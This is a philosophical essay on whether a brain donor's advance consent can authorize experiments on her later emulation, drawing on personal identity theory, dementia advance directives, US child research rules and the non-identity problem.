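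For research that doesn't benefit the subject, a directive has authority only under certain conditions. Anyone can check them for a patient with dementia, and could check them in the same way for a running emulation. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the directive can't authorize the study:

1. Is the subject of the research the same person who signed? A directive extends a person's authority over their own future, not over anyone else's.
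2. Does the subject now lack the capacity to decide about this particular study? If they have it, or regain it, the researchers must ask them.
3. Did the signer foresee the condition the subject is now in, and this type of research? Alzheimer's disease has a fairly well-known course, so a doctor can describe what is likely to happen and which procedures researchers use.
4. Do the risk and burden stay within a limit that the signer knew and accepted? The law usually sets that limit at minimal risk, even for people who would have accepted more.
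5. Is the subject free of any present objection, and able to show one? Resistance counts without words or reasons, but silence means little if the subject has forgotten that the study is happening or has no way to protest.

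## Is the emulation the person who consented?

Anyone who relies on a dementia patient's advance directive assumes that the patient is the same person who signed it. Most people accept this, since the family has usually watched her change gradually. The assumption is much less obviously true of an emulation, which starts running on a computer years after the donor has died.

To look at this question alone, suppose that Ruth signed a better form than her actual one. It described Experiments A, B and C in plain words and warned her that the emulation might be conscious, and she agreed to all three. The laboratory could then argue:

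1. A competent person may authorize risks to herself.
2. The emulation is Ruth.
3. Nothing since has cancelled her authorization.
4. The experiments are therefore authorized.

Drug trials already depend on premise 1, at least within the limits ethics committees set. Premise 3 fails if the emulation can and does withdraw Ruth's consent. But premise 2 has to hold first, because if the emulation is somebody else, Ruth was accepting risks on that person's behalf.

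"Is" has to mean numerical identity here, which requires the emulation and the donor to be one and the same individual, not just exactly alike. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, gives the example of the Rosetta Stone. Someone could make an atom-for-atom replica of it today, but only the original would date from the second century BC. Likewise, an emulation that thought and spoke exactly as Ruth did might be only a replica of her.

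### Bodily and psychological accounts

On a bodily account of identity, a person is a living human organism, or perhaps a brain, and lasts only as long as that organism or brain does. Ruth's organism died, and technicians sliced her brain. No part of it went into the computer, so the emulation is not Ruth, however much of her life it seems to remember.

Olson bases this conclusion on the claim that people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as human bodies largely do, but he thinks it can't survive losing all of it at once. For example, nobody could send a dog by telegraph, even if a skilled builder at the other end used a perfect description to build one. He adds that anyone who thinks Ruth moved to a computer must deny that she was ever an organism or a brain, because neither could have made the move.

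The usual objection to bodily accounts is a thought experiment about a transplant. *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives* (Gligorov and Vitrano, 2011) describes an accident that leaves one person with only a healthy brain and another with only a healthy body. Surgeons put the two together, and most people think the survivor is the person whose brain it was. This supports the view that a person goes where her mind goes, but it equally supports the view that a person is her brain. On the second view, Ruth did not become the emulation, because her brain was not transferred to it.

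On psychological accounts, a later person is Ruth if her mental life continues Ruth's through memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character, even if Ruth's body has not survived. Ruth at 71 may have remembered nothing of being six, but she remembered being 40, and at 40 she remembered being six. Philosophers call direct links such as these memories psychological connectedness, and overlapping chains of them psychological continuity. The later states must also depend causally on the earlier ones, so a stranger who happened to have the same thoughts would not count as Ruth.

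A faithful emulation seems to qualify. Its memories come from Ruth's synapses through a scanner, and on most psychological accounts this would mean that Ruth died and woke up 25 years later. A philosopher could avoid this result by requiring the causal chain to run through a living brain, but would then have to explain why a scanner that loses nothing breaks the chain. If the scanner loses something, the answer also depends on how much continuity is enough.

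Philosophers are divided about a very similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which 40.1% considered this death, 35.2% considered it survival, and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter.

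A laboratory couldn't resolve the disagreement by being more careful. Olson imagines two Wittgenstein societies with the same scan of the philosopher's brain. The British society wants to ask him a long list of questions but thinks he has suffered enough for philosophy, so it plans to make a replica. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract visitors. The Austrians could do nothing differently from the British to get him. Likewise, no procedure would let a laboratory start Ruth instead of a replica of her, and no test of the finished emulation would show which it had started.

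### Patterns and undiscovered facts

Some people who hope to live on in computers reply that a person is a pattern of information. If so, Ruth can be in a brain at one time and a computer at another, as a novel can be in a hardback and in an audiobook. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects like this. He points out that a person could then have as many instances as a book has copies.

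If Ruth is a pattern, deleting 99 copies in Experiment C might not end her existence, just as deleting 99 copies of a book leaves the book in existence. But the experiment gives each copy different settings, so their patterns soon differ, and a copy in distress gets no relief from being one of many. Olson's more basic objection is that a pattern, like a number, can't change. Ruth did change when she woke up, fell asleep and changed her mind. She may have been something that had a pattern, but then her survival depends on what sort of thing she was, which is the original dispute.

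Olson thinks the best defence of uploading may be the theory that objects are spread out in time and made of temporal parts, much as a road is made of stretches. On the most permissive version, any collection of parts makes up an object. These objects include one made up of Ruth until her death and the emulation afterwards, but also one made up of Ruth until her death and a laptop afterwards. Someone who thinks Ruth survived must explain why the first object is a person and the second isn't, presumably by appealing to psychological continuity again.

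Later discoveries might change what people think identity depends on. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) points out that people once had no way to establish who a child's biological father was, and might reasonably have thought that a father was simply whoever took on the role. The discovery of DNA added a fact that many people now consider important, though it did not refute that idea. Kent thinks a future science of consciousness might do something similar for identity. For example, it could give people reason to think that a person can have only one successor, or that emulations on ordinary computers are not their donors. Ruth would then have signed under a theory that everyone had abandoned by the time the emulation started.

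### Two copies of Ruth

The best-known difficulty for psychological accounts arises as soon as a laboratory runs the scan twice. Call the emulations Copy 1 and Copy 2. Both come from the same file by the same process, so if Copy 1 is Ruth, Copy 2 is too. But identity is transitive:

1. Ruth is Copy 1.
2. Ruth is Copy 2.
3. So Copy 1 is Copy 2.

At most one of the two copies can be Ruth. Suppose researchers run Experiment A on Copy 1, which panics, while Copy 2 calmly listens to music. If both were Ruth, they would be the same individual, and whatever was true of one would be true of the other. Ruth would then be both panicking and calm, which is impossible. We also have no more reason to identify her with one copy than with the other.

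Many defenders of psychological accounts therefore add a non-branching rule. A later person is Ruth only if she continues Ruth's mental life and nobody else does so at the same time. A single emulation would be Ruth, but if two were running, neither would be. Both would be new people who falsely believe they grew up with Ruth's parents.

The rule avoids the contradiction, but Olson doubts that it explains anything. Starting Copy 2 has no effect on Copy 1, so it is hard to see how it could prevent Copy 1 from being Ruth. The problem is worse if the scan is harmless and the person is still alive. If somebody scanned you this way tonight and started an emulation, two people would continue your mental life, and by the rule you would cease to exist without feeling anything. One can add that a surviving body takes priority over an emulation, but identity would then depend partly on the body, contrary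 to the original theory.

To preserve identity when a person divides in two, the philosopher David Lewis held that two people had shared the body all along. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects this "multiple occupancy" and instead distinguishes a type, such as a word, from its tokens, the written instances of that word. Lewis's view has an odd consequence for consent. Two people would have signed when Ruth did, or at least 100 if a laboratory later ran Experiment C, so the number of people in Ruth's kitchen would depend on a research budget approved 25 years later.

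### Parfit and Cerullo

Derek Parfit thought this search for identity was a mistake. If Ruth has two emulations, each has her memories and concerns, and her relation to each is as good as it would have been to a single emulation. If one emulation would have been as good as survival, adding a second can't make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter, rather than identity. Whether a given successor "is" Ruth may be an empty question, one that has no answer even when we know everything that happened.

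Parfit's argument is a persuasive account of what Ruth should hope for. If she wanted her mind to go on, a second copy gives her no reason for despair. The argument shows that her concern can extend to copies that aren't identical to her, but it doesn't follow that she may consent for them. A mother may care about her grown son's future as much as her own and still have no power to enrol him in a drug trial.

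The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo holds that the donor herself wakes up, and therefore accepts that she can wake up more than once, which he calls branching identity. Part of his evidence comes from surgery for severe epilepsy. Some patients have survived losing a whole hemisphere of the brain. In others, surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, which Cerullo thinks leaves two conscious selves. He argues that either hemisphere would have continued the patient's consciousness if the other had been removed, so each should also continue it when both remain. He proposes that consciousness continues in anything that has at least half of the original's psychological structure at the time of copying and is then activated.

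Whether these patients really have two selves is controversial, but the proposal would solve the problem of Ruth's two copies. Her consciousness would continue in both, and they would become separate selves with a shared past as their experiences diverged. Cerullo avoids the contradiction by giving up numerical identity, which he thinks rules out branching by definition.

However, the laboratory would have to weaken Premise 2 to say only that the emulation *continues* Ruth, and then show that this is enough for her consent to cover it. This is somewhat plausible, because if Copy 1 can truthfully think "I signed that form", the decision was its own, and the same is true of Copy 2. But Copy 1 could not consent for Copy 2 after the split.

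People who accept branching also disagree about Experiment C. McKenzie and colleagues report that some believe every branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose deletion is a death. Others, including Hayworth, think identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may sometimes be permissible as long as the memories persist. The one emulation that researchers keep would still have Ruth's memories, but deleting the other 99 would erase whatever they had learned or felt since they started.

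### The problem in dementia

Bioethicists faced a version of this problem with dementia long before it came up for emulations. If psychological continuity makes someone the same person, severe dementia may end one person's life and leave a different person in the same body. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Gligorov and Vitrano quote, note that an advance directive seems to have moral authority only over the person who wrote it, but the illnesses that bring it into use may destroy that person's identity. Gligorov and Vitrano compare a directive to a promise, which binds only the person who makes it.

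*Descendants and Advance Directives* traces this objection to Dresser and mentions that Buchanan called it "the slavery argument". The name is harsh but apt, since one person would be deciding what happens to another's body.

Buchanan and Brock themselves answer by setting a low threshold for continuity, so a patient with moderate dementia is still the person who signed. Only catastrophic damage ends her identity, and Buchanan argues in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* that such damage also destroys some of the preconditions for being a person. That leaves no new person for the directive to wrong. The directive can still apply because people have interests that outlast them, much as a will takes effect after death.

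That answer works much less well for Ruth. A low threshold would help the laboratory while only one emulation was running, but it doesn't solve the problem of a second copy. And if the emulation turns out not to be Ruth, nobody could say that no person remains, because it can talk, plan and remember. Ruth's surviving interests might cover what happens to her brain and her scan, but they don't give her authority over another person.

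The bioethicist David DeGrazia argues that we are essentially human animals, not essentially persons. He thinks most of us become persons and some of us later stop being persons, just as someone can stop being a student. A patient with severe dementia is the same animal that signed the directive, so the directive isn't being applied to somebody else. This answers the identity objection for dementia, but the emulation is not an animal. A defender of donor consent who accepted DeGrazia's reply would have to admit that Ruth is dead and that the emulation is not her.

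DeGrazia and Olson both hold bodily accounts of what we are, but White (2020) points out in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics* that neither thinks such an account settles practical questions. So one could agree that the emulation isn't Ruth and still ask whether its continuity with her gives her some say over it.

### Whether authority follows identity or continuity

To answer this, White draws on three reasons the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives for why people value making their own choices. A diner usually orders for himself because he knows what he likes. A husband may choose his wife's present himself, even if a friend has better taste, because the choice expresses something about him. An adult wants to decide what happens to her own body because denying her that choice treats her as less than an adult.

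Only the last of these supports a right to decide, and White thinks it depends on identity. You have a right to decide for yourself, so we must know whether the future person is you. The other two depend on connectedness. If your tastes and values have changed completely, your earlier choice is a poor guide to what you would enjoy now and no longer expresses anything you believe, even if you are undoubtedly the same person.

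Unlike a patient with severe dementia, who has the body of the person who signed but may share few of her values, a good emulation starts with nearly all of Ruth's values and none of her body. It may be closer to her in outlook than her 50-year-old self was. Her signature is therefore excellent evidence of what the emulation would agree to at first, but that evidence weakens as the emulation has experiences that Ruth never had.

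The experiments can weaken it too. White observes that a change in personality may preserve connectedness if the person already wanted the change. If Ruth had always wished she were more patient, Experiment B might bring the emulation closer to her ideal. If she considered boredom a useful warning that her time was being wasted, the same change would remove something she valued. Her signature would then become a worse guide to the emulation as the change went further.

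Evidence about someone's wishes is not permission from them. After 40 years of marriage, a man may predict his wife's answers better than she can, but he can't enroll her in research while she is able to decide. Gligorov and Vitrano want to replace identity with a test of psychological similarity, which they use to challenge directives when a patient has changed a great deal. The test makes sense for that purpose. It would be much more doubtful as a way to give Ruth power over somebody who merely resembles her, especially since they hold that a promise can't bind other people.

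Suppose a laboratory starts Ruth's emulation on Monday and plans to run Experiment A on Wednesday. On Tuesday, another laboratory starts a second emulation from a backup of the scan, on a computer in another country. The first team isn't told and has no way of finding out. Under a strict non-branching rule, neither emulation is now Ruth. If authority follows identity, her authority over the first emulation ended on Tuesday, and if the researchers go ahead on Wednesday, they do so without her consent, even though nothing about their emulation has changed.

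A rule that the emulation that started first keeps Ruth's identity would fail if the two laboratories started at the same moment. Whether researchers may alter someone's memory should depend on that person and what was agreed, and not on what a machine abroad is doing. Experiment C is an even clearer example because the experiment itself creates 100 copies. Under the non-branching rule, none of them would be Ruth, so starting the experiment would cancel the consent it relied on.

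Continuity avoids this absurdity. The first emulation has the same links to Ruth on Wednesday as it had on Monday, so any authority she had over it remains. But the example shows only that making a second copy couldn't end her authority, not that she had any on Monday.

Commitments could also multiply if they passed to everyone continuous with the person who made them. Max Marty, who ran a survey of people interested in cryonics (the preservation of the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), raises this problem in Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*. Suppose he pays you $100 today in return for $50 in 200 years, and by then there are 1,000 simulations of you. If every simulation inherits your debt, he collects $50,000, which you never agreed to pay. Likewise, a donor who accepts one hour of risk has not obviously accepted it on behalf of every copy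 that anyone might start.

So continuity makes Ruth's choice strong evidence, but the choice counts as permission only if it is the emulation's own. It would be if the emulation is Ruth, and perhaps if Cerullo is right about branching. A laboratory couldn't establish either. Wrongly assuming that the emulation is Ruth is the worse mistake, because the laboratory would then be experimenting on a stranger without permission. If it wrongly assumed that the emulation was somebody new, it would only be asking Ruth a question she had already answered.

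### What people who favour preservation believe

Donors might say they have already made up their minds about survival. In Marty's survey, about half of the respondents said that a digital copy made by destructively scanning their brain would be them in the ways they feel matter. Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* reports that the 244 respondents came largely from online cryonics communities, so the result may not hold for everyone who has signed up for preservation.

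Other answers suggest that this was more than a casual opinion for some of them. According to Frozen Futures, 43% said they would care as much about their uploaded self in 200 years as about themselves today. But about 45% denied that anything non-organic could be conscious, even in principle. Marty also described a future in which a revived patient learns that copies of his mind are doing menial jobs, such as running space probes. Among those who found this plausible, a third were very bothered by it. This scenario is close to Experiment B, and the reaction to it suggests that accepting emulation doesn't mean accepting every use of an emulation.

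People who work in preservation are more confident. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 practitioners to complete a questionnaire, and 22 did. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards expecting that an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience, including thirteen who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned against it, and one was unsure. Respondents with no interest in preservation for themselves could answer for somebody they knew who had signed up. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who chose this field are likely to be optimistic about it, and that some of their careers depend on it.

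None of this settles whether the emulation is the donor. If Ruth expected to survive as an emulation and her sister did not, a laboratory would still scan their brains and start their emulations in the same way. It would be surprising if Ruth survived and her sister didn't only because their expectations differed. Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, assumes a patient who is convinced that she will survive as an emulation, and concludes that she correctly regards preservation as a life-saving procedure. Her conviction is a good reason to let her choose preservation, but it doesn't make her correct.

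Cerullo also expects that most people will be persuaded once the first human emulation reports being the same person as the donor. They may well be, but the report would be weak evidence, because a faithful emulation would repeat what the donor already thought. One respondent told McKenzie and colleagues that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would naturally remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn what it was.

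*Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) gives belief a larger role by treating identity as a social construction. A society could decide that an emulation keeps the donor's name, marriage and bank account. It would be more worrying if the same decision made the donor's research consent binding on the emulation, because laboratories would then benefit if everyone believed that emulations are their donors.

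A donor's belief about whether she will wake up as the emulation does matter to what she meant by signing. If she thinks she will, she is accepting risks to herself. A donor who expects only an imitation may agree to Experiment B because she thinks no one could be harmed. If she is wrong and does wake up, she will face risks she never really accepted.

The table sets out the four possible answers for a donor who, like Ruth with the better form, understood and agreed to the experiments.

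| What the emulation is | What the donor's consent can do | If a second copy starts |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | It can authorize the experiments, within the usual limits on risk and unless she withdraws it. | Under a non-branching rule, neither copy is the donor, and her authority over both ends. |
| A continuer of the donor, though not strictly identical to her | It is strong evidence of what the emulation would accept at first. It is permission only if continuing the donor makes her decision the emulation's own. | Each copy has the same link to the donor, but neither can consent for the other. |
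| A different person | It can authorize the scan. The experiments need authorization from another source. | There are now two people who never agreed to anything. |
| No one, because the emulation isn't conscious | It governs the use of the donor's brain and data. The experiments wrong nobody inside the machine. | Nothing changes, except that there is another copy of her private data. |

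## Consenting on behalf of someone who does not yet exist

If the emulation is a new person, Ruth's better form, which describes all three experiments, records a decision about somebody else. Her decision might still authorize the experiments, since people do decide things for others, sometimes even for children they haven't had yet. Ruth might count as something like the emulation's parent, since it gets its memories and character from her. She might be its proxy, because she can predict its wishes well. Or she and the laboratory might claim the authority of makers, who usually decide what happens to the things they make.

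### Rothblatt's comparison with a newborn

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt took up the problem in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, a 2011 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She writes about "mindclones", conscious digital versions of particular people. Engineers would build them from a "mindfile", a collection of digital records about the person, possibly without scanning a brain. Mindclones raise the same consent problem as emulations, because somebody has to test the software before anyone knows it is safe, and a mind that first becomes conscious during the test can't have agreed to it.

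Her answer goes roughly like this:

1. When a person can't consent, someone else may do so for them, as parents do when they agree to experimental treatment for a newborn.
2. Whoever consents must have that person's best interests in mind, and must not be concerned mainly with the success of the experiment.
3. Nobody can consent to being born, so the lack of consent isn't a special fault of digital minds.
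4. A review board or another guardian can therefore consent for the mindclone, if it takes care to avoid harming it.

Engineers would work in stages to avoid harm. They would build moral reasoning first, then emotions whose signals end in a "black box", then memories. They would connect the three only after a board had approved. The first request would cover a small part of each module for a short time, and later requests would cover more, much as drug companies begin with a tiny dose. If instruments detected a serious problem, the engineers would put the mind to sleep. Rothblatt accepts that they may still create some "tortured minds" by accident.

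This cautious plan suits a mind that engineers assemble from parts, but a scan of Ruth's brain would presumably contain her reasoning, emotions and memories in overlapping circuits, with no obvious bridge to leave open. The laboratory could test isolated circuits and then run the whole emulation for one minute, but somebody might live through that minute. The black box is also doubtful. Rothblatt relies on a view she attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a being without a concept of itself can't really suffer from pain. Few people would accept this about the newborn in her comparison. And in her example of a new drug, the first dose goes to a healthy volunteer, who can agree to take it.

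Rothblatt also argues that a mindclone is the same person as the original, so the original's request is all the consent required, as with plastic surgery. That argument doesn't apply if the emulation is a new person. For new digital minds that aren't copies of anyone, she expects review boards to insist on a much slower process. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a copy that turned out to be a new person.

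Terasem, a movement Rothblatt co-founded, collects mindfiles in the hope that future software can recover a person's consciousness from them. Its consent form has separate questions for participants on whether they agree to be revived as a digital consciousness and whether they agree to be downloaded into a new body. Ruth's original form included neither question. But both questions are about being given a life, and someone who answers yes has not agreed to have their capacity for boredom reduced.

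The newborn comparison has a similar limit. Parents agree to experimental treatment because the baby is ill and the treatment may help. Under Rothblatt's second premise, they may not agree mainly for the sake of the research. Her argument therefore supports, at most, starting the emulation and treating it if something is wrong. The enhancement experiments are meant to find out whether a change works, so a guardian would need some other reason to allow them.

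### What American parents may permit

Parents can enrol a healthy child in some research that won't help the child. The US rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), known as Subpart D, which covers studies that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. Parents give "permission", and a child who is able to gives "assent", which means actively agreeing, not "mere failure to object". The review board checks that the study fits one of four categories and that the researchers will ask the right people. Unlike Rothblatt's board, which stands in for the mindclone, it doesn't usually stand in for the parents.

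| Type of study | What must be true | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | The researchers have adequate arrangements for permission and assent. | One parent can be enough. |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the available alternatives. | One parent can be enough. |
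| More than minimal risk, with no such prospect | The risk is only slightly above minimal, the experiences resemble those the child already has or can expect, and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. | Both parents, with exceptions such as death or sole custody. |
| Any other study | It addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and the health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public. | Both parents, with the same exceptions. |

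Ruth doesn't qualify as a parent under Subpart D, which defines a parent as a biological or adoptive parent. She isn't a guardian either, because a guardian must have legal authority to consent to the child's general medical care. A legislature could extend the definition to brain donors, but Ruth's death would still be a problem. When a study needs both parents' permission and one has died, the rules require only the survivor's permission and make no provision for a document the dead parent signed. That makes sense, because a parent is supposed to consider a particular study for a particular child and withdraw the child if it goes badly.

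The proxy role has the same timing problem. When Ruth signs, the emulation she would represent does not exist yet, and once it does, she can no longer represent it. At most, she can leave instructions for a living proxy.

So imagine a living guardian with all the powers of a parent, and take the three experiments in turn.

Experiment A might pass as minimal risk if earlier work had shown that an hour of better working memory was about as dangerous as a strong cup of coffee, but nobody would know that for the first emulation. The laboratory could then point to a direct benefit if the emulation had a poor memory and the experiment might lead to a lasting repair. If its memory was normal, the study would have to fit the third category, and the laboratory would have to argue that being an emulation is itself a "condition" and that the study would produce vital knowledge about it. That argument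 has some basis, since all emulations might gain from learning how emulated memory responds. But it is stronger for research on keeping emulations stable than for research on improving one emulation's memory.

For Experiment B, the laboratory would probably claim a direct benefit, because the emulation would feel less bored and distressed. But the rules require a comparison with the alternatives, and the obvious one is to give the emulation less repetitive work. A permanent change to what bothers someone is also hard to describe as a slight increase over minimal risk.

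Experiment C has the weakest case. The direct benefit has to go to the individuals who take the risk, and the 99 copies the laboratory deletes gain nothing from the success of the one it keeps. If deletion is anything like death, only the last category could allow it. That category has no fixed limit on risk, but the secretary must find that the study follows "sound ethical principles", and no secretary would approve a study designed to kill 99 of 100 children.

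Even for Experiment A, the researchers would have to ask the emulation for its assent. A board may waive assent if the children can't reasonably be consulted, or if the study offers them an important benefit they can't get elsewhere, but neither exception fits a healthy emulation that can hold a conversation. Parents have these powers only because their children are too young to decide, but an emulation with 71 years of memories may be competent from its first day.

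An emulation in the custody of the laboratory that made it is perhaps more like a ward, a child in the care of the state or an institution, than a child with parents. Subpart D has stricter rules for wards in the two riskiest categories of research. The study must either concern their status as wards or take place in a setting, such as a school or hospital, where most of the children taking part aren't wards. This presumably stops researchers from using orphanages as a convenient supply of subjects. The board must also require an advocate for each ward, who acts in the child's best interests throughout the study and has no connection with the researchers or the institution. A laboratory that houses only emulations would have trouble meeting the first requirement, but could easily meet the requirement for advocates.

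### Balthasar and the genie

Rules like these are useful only if people follow them, and Chomanski thinks the ethics of making emulations depends largely on whether they would. His concern is vulnerability, and he starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition. You are vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. An emulation is vulnerable in this way to whoever controls its computer. Small children are almost as dependent, but they grow out of it, whereas an emulation might have an adult's mind and stay dependent forever. Adults also accept dependence when they board a plane or fall in love, but they choose to, unlike the emulation.

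Chomanski tests this with a story in which a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with a high chance of a decent life. The child will carry an implant that Balthasar alone controls. With it, he can make the child cheerful or depressed, clever or slow, or kill it instantly. In the first version, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, and Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept. In the second, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy making others suffer, so accepting would be wrong. Our world is somewhere between the two. Chomanski argues that whether someone may create such a child here depends on how far we can rely on other people not to abuse their power over it.

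The story is a good reply to the view that creating a vulnerable person is always wrong, but it is much more about accepting the implant than using it. The just Balthasar may accept because he can be trusted with the controls, which he presumably leaves alone unless the child needs help. Experiment A raises the emulation's intelligence for an hour, Experiment B permanently adjusts its moods, and Experiment C uses the kill switch 99 times. Even a laboratory trustworthy enough to make an emulation would need a separate justification for each experiment.

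Since nobody is as reliable as the just Balthasar, Chomanski looks for institutions that would work for ordinary people. He is pessimistic about the familiar ones. Special interests could capture a licensing system, and several studies found that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. There is also little solid evidence about how well research ethics committees protect anyone. He suggests instead that emulations could earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, or choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes. Agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, since these would be potential customers.

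This might work for an emulation with a job and an internet connection, but Ruth's emulation is a research subject on a laboratory's computer, with no income and possibly no way to contact an agency.

In a footnote, Chomanski remarks that things would be easier if emulation preserved personal identity, because people could contract with protection agencies before being emulated. On the present assumption, Ruth would be making the contract for somebody else. That seems less of an obstacle than the footnote suggests. Grandparents set up trusts for grandchildren who haven't been born, and nobody asks what authority they have over those grandchildren, because the trust only gives them something. Ruth could pay a lawyer to check on the emulation, or release her scan on condition that the laboratory never runs more than one copy. She would need authority over the emulation to expose it to risk,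 but not to protect it.

### "It would not exist otherwise"

The laboratory might argue that an emulation with a life worth living has no grounds to complain about the experiments. The emulation exists only because of the project, and the project was funded only because of the experiments.

Philosophers call the difficulty behind this reply the non-identity problem. It comes up in court when a child sues over a medical decision that also led to the child's existence. Foster, Hope and McMillan, in *Submissions from non-existent claimants*, give the obvious objection that without the decision the claimant "would never have existed at all". McMahan (2001), in *Wrongful Life*, describes a negligent physician who screens a couple for a genetic defect and wrongly assures them that there is no risk. Suppose they then have a child with a moderately severe cognitive impairment. A correct result might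 have led them to delay and have a healthy child, but that child would have come from a different egg and sperm, which McMahan notes in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* is enough to make it a different child. If the life of the child they actually had is worth living, it is hard to say whom the physician has harmed.

That puzzle is real, but it applies only to conditions the person could not have existed without. Once Ruth's emulation is running, it can continue without Experiment A. Suppose a company pays for a couple's fertility treatment on condition that the child joins a painful drug trial at age six. The girl would not exist without that agreement, but her parents still may not enroll her in the trial, because Subpart D makes no exception for children conceived for the purpose. Her parents might owe the company a refund, but she has no obligation to it.

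A laboratory could respond by editing the file before running it, so that the emulation never minded dull work, instead of reducing the emulation's boredom once it was running. Experiment C already works this way, because each copy starts with its own settings. Suppose that Copy 57 wakes up with a setting that makes it permanently anxious. If a copy with any other setting would have been somebody else, Copy 57 can't say that the laboratory made it worse off. It's unclear whether a different setting would have produced somebody else, since emulations have no egg and sperm to settle which individual they are. But it might have, and then the non-identity problem would apply in full.

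The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has an answer that doesn't depend on Copy 57 having been better off before. She thinks harm consists in being in certain bad states, such as pain or disability, whatever the alternative was. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a course handout on her 1999 paper, gives the example of Jimmy, who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. On Shiffrin's view, causing Jimmy to exist with his condition can harm him, but it can't if harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

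She then separates two reasons for harming people without asking them. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of danger, because this saves him from something worse. Nobody may break his arm just to give him a benefit. In her best-known example, a rich man can't communicate with the people on a neighbouring island, so he drops gold on them from a plane. Most of them are simply richer, but one is hit and breaks his arm. He may well be better off overall, and even glad about it, but the rich man still wronged him by taking that risk with his body for a gift he hadn't asked for. Creating a new person is more like dropping the gold than like the rescue, because nobody suffers from never having existed. (If the emulation were Ruth herself, starting it might be a rescue.)

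The usual objection is that this would condemn every parent, since every life includes some pain. Shiffrin doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong, although some philosophers have used her argument to reach that conclusion. Copy 57 still has a stronger complaint than most children. Parents can't prevent all of a child's pain, but they generally try to limit it. The laboratory chose 100 settings knowing that some would probably be bad, because it wanted to find out which ones were.

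Another article called *Wrongful Life* makes a simpler argument based on rights. It argues that anyone who knowingly brings a child into existence in a situation where the child can't enjoy a right has violated that right. If people have a right not to be experimental subjects without their agreement, the laboratory violates Copy 57's right by starting it as part of the experiment, however pleasant its life may be. This argument doesn't depend on the troublesome comparison between Copy 57's existence and its never having existed.

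### Shaping a mind to suit its makers

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes what could happen if makers took full advantage of their position. In its example, a fictional company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is incoherent at first, and the company spends millions of years of her subjective time making her safe and useful. Engineers repeatedly induce stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. They erase her memories and deceive her into thinking she has escaped. They find that she does paperwork best when she believes she has just returned from a nice holiday, so they keep resetting her to that state. In the end she sincerely holds the values they chose for her.

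Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this story, including inflicting suffering, destroying earlier versions of Emma, brainwashing her, exploiting her labour and stunting her abilities. OpenMind improves some of her abilities, such as memory and speed, but chooses them for their usefulness and safety. A laboratory could present Experiment A as a gift to the emulation and choose what to enhance in the same way. The volunteers had eagerly agreed to the scans, but it is hard to see how their agreement would excuse any of the ten wrongs.

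OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good on the whole, and that it would never have created her without the safety testing. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Stealing $1,000 from a colleague wrongs her even if you once helped her get a much larger pay rise. They add that a good life for one Emma can't make up for what the company did to another. So in Experiment C, no amount of happiness for the surviving copy would compensate the 99.

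The company could also try to make Emma want whatever it plans to do to her. Bradley and Saad object that someone created to approve of her own servitude may lack self-respect, and may never get a fair chance to examine and change her values. That objection also applies to an emulation that wakes up already indifferent to dull work. Asking Emma for consent would not help much, because the company would first have to engineer the mind that gives it, and she couldn't have consented to that.

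Ruth's emulation would be in a different position because, if the laboratory starts it from an unedited scan, it would wake with values that Ruth formed over 71 years and that no engineer chose. This makes Experiment B more objectionable than some of what happens to Emma early on, when she hardly has any values to override. But it also means the laboratory can ask for consent before it has shaped the answer. If the researchers wait until after Experiment B, the emulation may say it is glad they went ahead, and they will have no way of knowing whether it would have agreed beforehand.

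## When the emulation refuses, and when it cannot answer

Researchers could ask Ruth's emulation for consent, which they can't do with a patient who has severe dementia. If the scan and the model are good, the emulation remembers signing the form, can follow an explanation of Experiment A, and can say no. But a laboratory with Ruth's better form, which describes all three experiments, may be tempted to treat it as an advance research directive and not ask the emulation.

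The form would fail even the five conditions for relying on a dementia patient's directive. Nobody can establish that the emulation is the person who signed. Even if the emulation is Ruth, a faithful emulation can decide for itself, and that is enough to defeat the laboratory's plan. Similarly, under English law, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply if the patient has capacity when doctors propose the treatment.

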